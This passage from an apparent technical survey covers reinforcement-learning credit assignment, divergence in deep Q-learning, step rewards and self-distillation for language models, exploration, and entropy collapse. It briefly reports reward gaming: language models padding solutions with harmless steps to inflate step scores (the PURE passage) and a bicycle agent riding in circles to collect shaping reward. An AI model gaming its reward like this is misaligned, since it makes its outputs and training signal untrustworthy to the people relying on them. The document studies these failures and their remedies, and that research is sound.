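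Wrong initial values are another source of bias, and one-step TD learning corrects them slowly. For example, an agent might walk down a corridor of ten states with a reward of 1 at the end, no discounting, a learning rate of 0.1 and initial values of zero. The first episode changes only the last state's value, to 0.1. The second raises the value of the state before it to 0.01. The first state's value doesn't change until the tenth episode, when it rises by $0.1^{10}$, or one ten-billionth.

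Multi-step returns spread the reward faster by using $n$ actual rewards before they bootstrap:

$$G_{t:t+n} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n}).$$

With $n = 1$, the $n$-step return is the TD target, and when $n$ reaches the end of the episode, it is the Monte Carlo return. A larger $n$ lowers the bias from wrong value estimates but raises the variance.

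Eligibility traces blend returns of all lengths without storing the whole episode. Each state has a trace that jumps when the agent visits it and then fades:

$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}\{S_t = s\}, \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s) \ \text{ for every } s.$$

A surprise at step $t$ thus changes the values of all recently visited states at once. The parameter $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how quickly the traces fade. Setting it to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo learning if the agent applies its updates at the end of the episode. The following table uses end-of-episode updates for the ten-state corridor, where the correct value is 1.

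| Method | Value of the first state after 1 episode | After 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.100 | 0.651 |
| Eligibility traces, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.039 | 0.367 |
| Five-step returns | 0 | 0.264 |
| One-step TD | 0 | 0.0000000001 |

The corridor involves no chance, so Monte Carlo returns have no variance there. In noisier tasks, the ranking of the methods can change. Sutton and Barto report that some degree of bootstrapping did much better than complete returns in two of their standard tests, predicting a random walk and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

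### Credit by influence rather than recency

Discounting and fading traces both give more credit to recent actions, which is misleading when the important action came early. An agent may pick up the key, wander for hundreds of steps and then happen upon the reward. The last steps then get more credit than picking up the key. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, methods that rely only on closeness in time usually underperform on tasks with delayed effects.

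RUDDER, a method from 2019, instead trains a network to predict the final return from the episode so far. The credit for each step is the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = \hat R(s_{0:t}) - \hat R(s_{0:t-1}).$$

In the button task, the ideal prediction jumps from 0.5 to 1 or 0 after the first choice and then stays constant. The credits match the ideal TD errors, but the network learns the credits from whole episodes, so the information doesn't have to travel back one step at a time.

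Hindsight credit assignment compares how probable an action was beforehand with how probable it looks once the return $z$ is known:

$$A(s,a,z) = \Big(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s, z)}\Big)\, z.$$

After a reward of 1, the first choice must have been A, so $P$ is 1 and the credit is $(1 - 0.5/1) \times 1 = 0.5$. A later choice is still equally likely to have been A or B, so its credit is $1 - 0.5/0.5 = 0$. Both methods need enough episodes to learn their predictions, and in a small sample an irrelevant choice may correlate with the reward by chance.

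### How bootstrapping can diverge

Bootstrapping can also make value estimates grow without limit. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with two states whose estimated values are $w$ and $2w$, where $w$ is a single adjustable weight. The first state always leads to the second with a reward of 0. If $w$ is 10, the estimates are 10 and 20, so the transition looks like an improvement, and the TD update raises the first estimate by increasing $w$. This raises the second estimate by twice as much, so the gap between them widens.

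The TD error is $0 + \gamma\,2w - w = (2\gamma - 1)w$, so each update gives

$$w \leftarrow \big(1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big)\,w.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, the multiplier is $1 + 0.1 \times 0.98 = 1.098$. After 100 updates, $w$ has grown from 10 to about 115,000, although its correct value is 0 if all later rewards are 0. This growth occurs whenever the discount factor is above one half, and a smaller step size only slows it.

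Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three stops the growth in this example. If a table stored the two values separately, the first would settle at 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. If the targets were complete returns of 0, each update would multiply $w$ by 0.9. With on-policy training, the agent would also update the second state as often as it left it. If that state ended the episode with a reward of 0, its update would multiply $w$ by 0.6, and the two updates together would multiply it by about 0.66.

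Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows the same instability in a complete task. It has seven states and eight weights, every reward is zero, and the weights can represent the correct values exactly. The estimates still diverge at any positive step size, even when the updates use exact expectations instead of random samples. Updating the states as often as the policy under evaluation would visit them restores convergence.

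According to Murphy, the problem arises because bootstrapping methods generally don't minimise a fixed objective. In supervised learning, a small enough step along the exact gradient reduces the loss, but in bootstrapping the target changes as the estimate changes. On-policy TD learning is guaranteed to converge with a linear approximation, but neural networks aren't linear, and *Learning to Play* mentions an example in which on-policy training also diverged.

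Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training are each hard to give up. Large problems need function approximation, and without bootstrapping, agents usually need more data and memory. On-policy training is often adequate, but an agent that learns predictions about many policies from one stream of experience cannot follow all those policies at once, so it needs off-policy training. Sutton and Barto describe gradient-TD methods, which minimise a proper objective but roughly double the computation.

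### How often deep networks diverge

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that deep Q-learning, the method behind the 2013 Atari agent, combines all three ingredients: a neural network, bootstrapping, and learning from stored experience that older policies produced. Yet it learned to play many games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues examined how often deep Q-learning becomes unstable. They trained 336 versions of it on 57 Atari games, three times each, for a total of more than 57,000 runs.

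Rewards in these runs lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. The researchers called any estimate beyond 100 "soft divergence". No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence was common, occurring in 61 percent of runs with ordinary Q-learning. Many estimates rose above a million and later fell back to plausible values.

Runs with soft divergence tended to play worse. Some agents still played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action doesn't need the values to be correct.

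Ordinary Q-learning showed soft divergence in 94 percent of runs with one-step targets and 21 percent with ten-step targets. Replaying surprising transitions more often made the data more off-policy and raised the rate from 52 to 77 percent. The rate also rose with network size, from 53 percent for small networks to 67 percent for larger ones, although the larger networks played better. The researchers had expected larger networks to diverge less often because they behave more like tables.

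The usual protection is a target network, a copy of the network that the algorithm updates only occasionally. The target becomes

$$Y = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{copy}}(S_{t+1}, a),$$

so an update cannot immediately raise the target it is chasing. In the experiments, the copy changed every 2,500 agent steps. Applied to the two-state example, a frozen copy with a weight of 10 lets the first state's estimate approach 19.8 and stop. The next copy allows 39.2 and the one after that 77.6. The weight still diverges, but it grows by a factor of at most 1.98 per copy. Without the copy, 2,500 updates would multiply it by a number with more than 100 digits.

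The maximum in the target also causes instability. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate averages +0.5. Double Q-learning reduces this overestimation by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another. When the target network was the evaluator, the rate of soft divergence fell to about 10 percent. Correcting the overestimation without evaluating on the target network left the rate at 33 percent, so both changes helped.

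Deep Q-learning can be stable without a target network. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) analysed when an update brings value estimates closer together and when it drives them apart. They used the result to design an algorithm that trained stably without a target network and performed near or above the best methods of the time on simulated robot tasks.

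### One reward for a whole answer

GRPO, the group method described earlier for language models, avoids the deadly triad because it has no value function to bootstrap from, but it gives every token of an answer the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites a setup for SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the third turn of a 64-turn run contains the only mistake, the 61 sensible turns after it get the same penalty as the mistake.

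Counting tokens overstates the noise, because most tokens are nearly certain. In the button task, an irrelevant choice with probability $p$ gives a variance of $p(1-p)/4$. That is 1/16 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.0025 at $p = 0.99$, a twenty-fifth as much. An answer of 10,000 tokens may contain only a few hundred real choices. CARL, a method covered in the survey, takes advantage of this by training only on the agent's most uncertain actions. It performed as well as training on all actions and needed 72 percent fewer gradient updates. But uncertainty is only a rough guide to importance, since a model can give similar probabilities to two equally good wordings.

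Longer tasks have produced clearer failures. The survey reports that agents in the RAGEN experiments settled into repetitive, safe behaviour when they received only a final reward, a pattern the researchers named the "echo trap". In experiments with ArCHer, another method, agents given standard training on final rewards did not learn to act effectively over several turns, but agents trained with a version that first estimated the value of each turn did.

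### Scores for individual steps

A process reward is a score for an intermediate step, such as one line of a proof, and a process reward model is a model that gives these scores. People can label the steps used to train it. Math-Shepherd, an early automatic method, instead samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

The continuations can also supply values directly, without a separate scoring model. VinePPO estimates the value of a partial answer $h_t$ as

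$$V(h_t) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)},$$

the success rate of $K$ continuations. If three of eight continuations succeed before a step and six of eight after it, the step appears to have raised the chance of success by 0.375. This is Monte Carlo estimation again, with its usual variance. Near a success rate of one half, detecting a change of 0.05 at the level of one standard error takes about 200 continuations on each side of the step. VinePPO nevertheless did better on two sets of mathematics problems than versions that learned the values with a network.

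Step scores can reward the wrong behaviour. Cheng and colleagues (2025), whose method PURE the survey describes, point out that models can gain reward by adding safe steps that contribute nothing. Suppose a sound solution has four steps scored 0.9 each, for a total of 3.6. A padded one has nine harmless steps at 0.9 and one fatal error at 0.1, for a total of 8.2. Training on the sum favours the padded solution. PURE replaces the sum of future step rewards with their minimum:

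$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}\Big].$$

With the minimum, the sound solution scores 0.9 and the flawed one 0.1. Gernitis's runs with step rewards collapsed because of how the rewards were added up, so the way step scores are combined can matter in practice too. Taking the minimum doesn't help if the scorer gives the fatal error 0.9.

Other methods use the model to evaluate its own work. SPRO removes a step and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. The survey reports that SPRO trains 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO. CAPO has the model write a critique of each step and converts the critiques into scores, but the model may systematically score its own work too highly.

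Step scores are harder to obtain for agents. An algebraic step is right or wrong when the model writes it, but the usefulness of a web search depends on the results. Sampling continuations from the middle of a task also requires restoring every file and web page to its earlier state.

### Learned critics

A critic is a value network trained alongside the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, combines the critic's TD errors into an advantage for each token:

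$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

This is generalised advantage estimation, which uses $\lambda$ much as eligibility traces do. It works only as well as the critic does. Suppose the critic in the 100-choice button task estimates one half in every state, and $\gamma$ is 1. The only nonzero TD error comes at the end, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ the first choice gets an advantage of about ±0.003, compared with ±0.5 for the irrelevant last choice. With $\lambda = 1$ every choice gets ±0.5, as with an outcome reward.

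Training an accurate critic for answers thousands of tokens long is hard, which is one reason GRPO doesn't use one. Critics are still attractive for training agents because bootstrapping avoids rerunning the environment. AgentPRM trains its step scorer with TD learning and reports eight times the sample efficiency of a scorer trained on sampled continuations. SWEET-RL uses its critic only during training and gives it information the agent will not have, such as the correct answer.

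Scores from a critic or a language-model judge are predictions, and it may be impossible to confirm them from records alone. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves this with a hidden variable. To illustrate the argument, suppose a coding agent's logs show that it ran the tests in half of its tasks, for reasons the logs don't record, and that every task succeeded. If running the tests was essential in those tasks and would have been harmless in the others, it raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. If it was optional in those tasks and would have caused failure in the others, it lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points. The logs are identical in both cases, so they don't show whether the credit should be positive or negative. Rerunning the tasks from the same saved state with the other choice would show which case is true.

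### Turning written feedback into scores for tokens

An error message often identifies the mistake, whereas a learner given only a reward of 0 has to find it. In the button task, the message "the first choice was wrong" would let the learner judge that choice after one episode, without noise from the other choices. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses such messages to score each token, without a separate teacher.

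Their method, SDPO, has the model answer a question $x$ and collects feedback $f$, such as a runtime error. The same model then rereads its answer with the feedback in the prompt. It doesn't write a new answer, but computes how probable each token would now be. The advantage of a possible token $\hat y_t$ has the same form as in on-policy distillation, with the model that has seen the feedback as the teacher:

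$$A_t(\hat y_t) = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback asked it not to include $n$. Most tokens had an advantage near zero, and the negative ones marked the mistake.

On competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. SDPO can also learn when every attempt fails, because failed programs still produce error messages. On problems so hard that the untrained model had less than a 3 percent chance of solving them in 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

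The advantage was less consistent when the environment returned only a score, and SDPO used a successful answer to the same question as feedback on the failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues compared the methods on four sciences and tool use with two models, giving each run five hours of training. SDPO did better in seven of the ten comparisons. GRPO did better in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo3-7B. SDPO's largest gain was in chemistry with Olmo3-7B, from 56.7 to 80.0 percent. Over the other nine comparisons, it led by only about one point on average.

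The self-teacher changes as the model learns, as a bootstrapped value does. Hübotter and colleagues found that training was steadier when the teacher was a slowly updated average of the model's weights or stayed close to the initial model. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) also describes using a lagged copy of the model as the teacher. This remedy resembles a target network, but the teacher estimates token probabilities rather than future reward.

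A related method trains on corrected answers instead of scoring the original ones. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model answers, receives a critique and tries again. The model then learns to give the improved answer from the original prompt alone.

The feedback can come from the model's own review of a finished attempt. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the model write two to five bullet points about what went wrong or right, adds these notes to the prompt, and uses the resulting probabilities to score the tokens of new answers. Qwen3-8B reached 73.3 percent on the 2024 AIME problems and 31.2 percent on SWE-Bench-Lite, with about 3.8 times less compute than GRPO. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the scores identify the exact cause of a failure. They call the reward "unhackable" because a token can score well only if the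 model with the notes in its prompt gives it a high probability, but this is reassuring only if those probabilities favor the right tokens.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that a better teacher can temporarily make the student worse. Suppose three possible answers have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, for an average reward of 0.400. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49, for an average of 0.505. SDPO's basic loss, the reverse KL divergence, strongly penalises the middle answer because the teacher almost never gives it. After an idealised step of size 0.01, the student's probabilities are about 0.104, 0.588 and 0.308. Most of the probability taken from the middle answer has gone to the worst one, so the average reward has fallen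 to 0.398. With a fixed teacher, enough steps would raise the student's average to 0.505, but a self-teacher changes during training.

Their second objection is that SDPO compares student and teacher at each token separately, so an early choice gets no blame for leading to later disagreement between the two. In a two-step example, this approach settles at an average reward of 1/3, while an update that includes later disagreement reaches 2/5.

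Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, passes disagreement at later tokens back to earlier ones and replaces the reverse KL divergence with forward cross-entropy, which moves the student's probabilities directly towards the teacher's. In the three-answer example, the same small step raises the average reward to 0.401. In training runs with Qwen3-8B on four sciences, DistIL generally scored higher than SDPO. In biology, SDPO's chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell markedly after about 100 steps, while DistIL's stayed comparatively stable.

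## Finding reward in the first place

Credit assignment needs at least one reward that differs from the rest. If every episode so far has ended with a reward of 0, the agent has no success to trace back to an action, and neither a critic nor an eligibility trace can help. The agent first has to find a nonzero reward by trying different actions, which is the problem of exploration.

An agent can't try a new action and repeat its best known one in the same attempt, so it has to weigh the reward it gives up by exploring against what it might gain later. Suppose the robot knows a ten-step route, worth 0.387 at a discount factor of 0.9. An unexplored corridor has a 10 percent chance of being a five-step shortcut worth 0.656, and is otherwise a dead end. Trying the corridor once lowers the robot's expected return by 0.322 in that episode and raises it by 0.027 in every later one. Exploring is therefore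 worthwhile only if the robot has at least 12 episodes left afterward.

### The combination lock

If a task gives a reward of 1 only when 20 binary choices are all right, an agent choosing at random needs $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, attempts on average to get its first reward. Never repeating a failed combination only halves that number.

Now suppose a wrong choice ends the attempt at once, and the agent can see where it stopped. With only two options, a failure at the seventh choice shows that the other option was right. The agent can fail at most once at each of the 20 choices, so it opens the lock within 21 attempts. The reward is as sparse as before, so the improvement comes entirely from the observation. An agent that learns only from the reward, as REINFORCE does, would still need about a million attempts.

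| What the agent can use | Attempts needed to open the lock |
|---|---|
| Reward only, random choices | About 1,050,000 on average |
| Reward only, no combination tried twice | About 524,000 on average |
| The place where each attempt went wrong | 11 on average, 21 at most |
| Practice that starts at the last choice and moves back one choice at a time | 30 on average, 40 at most |
| One demonstration | 1 |

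### Exploration strategies and their assumptions

The simplest strategy is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. This works if a reward is only a few random actions away from what the agent already does. But random steps tend to cancel out, so a robot that starts at the closed end of a corridor and steps forward or back at random needs about 10,000 steps to get 100 steps away.

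Optimistic methods treat an uncertain action as if it might be good. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule for gambling machines picks the machine with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(a)}},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the machine's average payout so far, $n(a)$ is the number of times the player has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls. Suppose machine A has averaged 0.6 over 90 pulls and machine B 0.5 over 10. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.46, so the player tries B again. As B's count grows its bonus shrinks, and the player gives up on it if the payouts stay low. The rule assumes that the player meets the same few choices many times.

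A novelty bonus extends this idea to long tasks by adding a term such as $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ to the reward, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ and $\beta$ scales the bonus. With camera images almost every state is new, so researchers estimate familiarity instead, for example from a network's error in predicting the next image. The assumption is that unfamiliar places lead to reward. It fails when the environment contains a television showing random noise, because the noise stays unpredictable and an agent rewarded for prediction errors may never stop watching.

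An agent can also return to a promising state and explore from there, so that it doesn't have to reach that state by luck again. This requires a simulator that can restore saved states, or another reliable way of getting back. Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can already do the task. A curriculum, which orders tasks from easy to hard, requires easy versions that teach something about the hard one. In self-play, a program practises against copies of itself, so the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. This suits games with a winner and a loser, but a mathematics problem has no opponent, so its difficulty doesn't adjust to the learner.

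### Montezuma's Revenge

The 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration. The player searches an underground temple and earns the first points by reaching a key beyond ladders, a rope and a rolling skull. Most mistakes on the way lose the player a life. DeepMind's deep Q-network agent, in results published in 2015, played many of 49 Atari games at a human level but scored 0 on this one. It explored by epsilon-greedy, which sometimes chooses a random action, and random actions almost never led to the key.

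In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues added a novelty bonus computed from a model of how familiar each screen was. Their agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. Two years later, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen at OpenAI used a single human demonstration to train an agent to score 74,500 points. They started the agent near the end of the demonstration and moved the starting point back whenever it could match the human's score.

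Yuri Burda and colleagues, also in 2018, passed the average human score of about 4,700 without a demonstration. Their method, random network distillation, trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the imitation error, which is large on unfamiliar screens. The method avoids most of the television problem because the current screen fully determines the fixed network's output.

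Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore in 2019. It kept an archive of the states it had reached, restored one of them and explored from there. On Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged more than 43,000 points without special knowledge of the game, and more than 650,000 when given features such as the room number and the keys the player held. The original version relied on restoring the emulator's memory, and a physical robot can't return to an earlier state that way. It also needed a second stage of training to make its solutions robust to randomness.

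### Reward shaping

A designer who knows roughly what progress looks like can add small rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the robot starts ten steps from its goal, with a discount factor of 0.99, and gets an extra 0.1 for every step that brings it closer. Going straight to the goal earns 1.87. Stepping forward and back forever earns 5.03, because the robot collects 0.1 on every second step and loses nothing when it steps back. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

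Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping is safe. The designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

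If final states have a potential of 0, every policy gains the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies does not change. With a potential of −0.1 times the distance to the goal, the robot gains 1 whatever it does. Going straight to the goal now earns 1.91 and pacing back and forth earns 1.

The result guarantees that the best policy stays the best, but not that the agent learns it faster. If the potential equals the true value of each state under the best policy, every best action gets a shaped reward of 0 and every other action gets a negative one, so the agent never has to look more than one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train the agent. A poor potential can steer the agent into a dead end and keep it there for a long time.

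### Groups of answers that all fail

A language model explores by sampling answers from its own probabilities. In GRPO, a group of answers contributes no gradient if all of them are wrong or all of them are right. With a pass rate $p$ and $G$ independent answers, the probability that all are wrong is $(1-p)^G$. At a pass rate of 1 percent, this is $0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$ for groups of 16, so the model learns nothing about that problem from about 85 percent of them. The table gives the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

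| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These groups are common in practice. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a popular set of 17,000 training problems, and it solved fewer than half of them at least once in 32 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every answer failed and the model's performance. Some of that correlation is inevitable, since a weaker model fails more often whatever the cause.

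Failed answers can still differ in useful ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines a group of eight failures on one programming task. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without running code, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three ran code up to the eight-turn limit but committed to a flawed algorithm. The paper's method shows a teacher copy of the model what went wrong and trains the model on the teacher's probabilities, much as methods that learn from written feedback do.

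### Getting a first success on a hard problem

Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it almost never solved. Ordinary training eventually produced some successes on about 6 percent of them. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, didn't raise that share. Instead, the model's outputs became increasingly random until it could not recover. Loosening the limits on the size of each update had a similar effect.

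Qu and colleagues also trained directly for pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. This did worse than ordinary training, because a problem with a pass rate near zero also has a pass@k near zero. Mixing in easier problems didn't help either. The model quickly improved on the easy ones and then stalled on the hard ones, an effect they call ray interference.

Giving the model the beginning of a correct solution worked better. The method, POPE, adds a short prefix of a human-written solution to some prompts and rewards the model only for what it writes next. Without seeing prefixes at test time, the model solved 10 percent more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts than it did with standard training. Its single-attempt accuracy on contest problems rose from 48 percent before training to as much as 58 percent. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes the prefixes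 from correct solutions that earlier models had found, which avoids paying people to write them.

The right amount of the solution to reveal depends on the problem and the stage of training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length of the revealed prefix throughout training to keep the success rate, $p$, near 50 percent. At that rate, the variance of rewards within a group, $p(1-p)$, is largest, and the group contains the most pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The method removes the prefixes towards the end of training. With the same training compute, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy on held-out hard problems, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 1.6 times. The compute comparison excludes a one-time calibration run, so the real advantage is somewhat smaller.

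Programming tasks offer another way to find reward, because a program can pass some of its tests without passing them all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles in an invented programming language that no model could have seen before. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and plain GRPO made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed got training started, but improvement stopped after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100 percent. The partial reward had apparently raised the chance of a complete solution just enough for sampling to find one.

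### How training reduces variety

Once a model has found some successes, training can narrow its search too far. Suppose a problem has two correct answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong one with probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1. But the expected policy-gradient update multiplies this advantage by each answer's probability, so it raises the first answer's logit by 0.06 and the second's by only 0.03. The more common answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward.

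Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general version of this effect. A policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, measures how spread out its choices are. Under simplifying assumptions, an update changes it in proportion to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\,L(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $L$ is the action's log-probability minus its average. Rewarding an action that is already likely lowers the entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one raises it. Since a good base model already tends to favour correct answers, entropy usually falls. Petrenko and colleagues also found a purely technical cause. A common 16-bit number format rounds the probability ratios in a way that holds back increases for unlikely tokens, and using full precision for the model's outputs fixes this.

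Researchers disagree on how much falling entropy matters. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work that fitted performance $R$ to entropy $H$ with the formula $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$. Under this formula, performance improves only as entropy falls, and it can't exceed $b - a$, its value when entropy reaches zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without any loss of entropy, and that the relationship between the two varies considerably across tasks. The formula seems to describe particular training runs rather than a general law.

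The loss of variety also spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared a model during training with its untrained version, giving both the same number of attempts at the training questions. The model in training solved questions faster at first but solved fewer in the end. It also produced fewer distinct answers than the untrained model on questions it had never solved. Those questions gave it no gradient, so the loss of variety came from training on the questions it had solved.

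Their remedy is close to the UCB rule. There are too many possible whole answers to count each one, but the untrained model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. Song and colleagues therefore added a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a final answer that had appeared $N$ times. The plain bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve its test scores, possibly because it led the model to keep returning to answers already shown to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus, which penalized frequent answers, improved the test scores as well.

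Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of lost diversity in finished models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through every stage of training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The reasoning model lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity when it was trained on examples written by two other models, then regained 4 percentage points during reinforcement learning. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent. These figures are averages over 15 tasks, including some that the reward didn't cover, such as writing stories and summaries. But on school mathematics, the reinforcement-learning stage of another Olmo model removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity.

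### New abilities or greater reliability

In 2025 these findings fed an argument over whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new. The usual evidence is pass@k, which for a problem with pass rate $p$ is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 2 percent. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 percent and lowers it on the second to 0. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 11 to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent. The trained model is better for a user who wants a single answer, but the base model is more useful to someone who can check hundreds of attempts.

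Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing of the curves in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success. The researchers read its answers to the hardest school problems it solved and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. They concluded that training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

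Later work has supported this view for many models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with their starting models and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. With tight token limits, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but the starting models reached 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. Newly solved problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points. All 20 starting models had already learned long reasoning from other models, which left less for reinforcement learning to add.

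Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the gain from RL training to particular words. They let a base model write each answer but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4 percent of the time. Training had raised accuracy on contest problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent, and this combination of the two models recovered 90.5 percent of that gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", with no other change, recovered 35 percent. The combination also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did, and solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model.

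Some of the evidence is thin for the claim that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes this claim without qualification, and reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 while single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The two pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may be due to a single problem.

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that researchers built themselves. On one of these, the invented puzzle language, the model went from no solutions in 128 attempts to solving all the test puzzles. It then handled harder versions and, in other tasks, combinations of familiar skills, but did poorly when a task needed a different kind of solution.

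In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. They trained it on strings of letters and rules for shortening them, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single letter, and on harder problems the step-by-step solution was too long for the 256-token limit. On the two hardest levels, the model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it solved such problems within 16 attempts.

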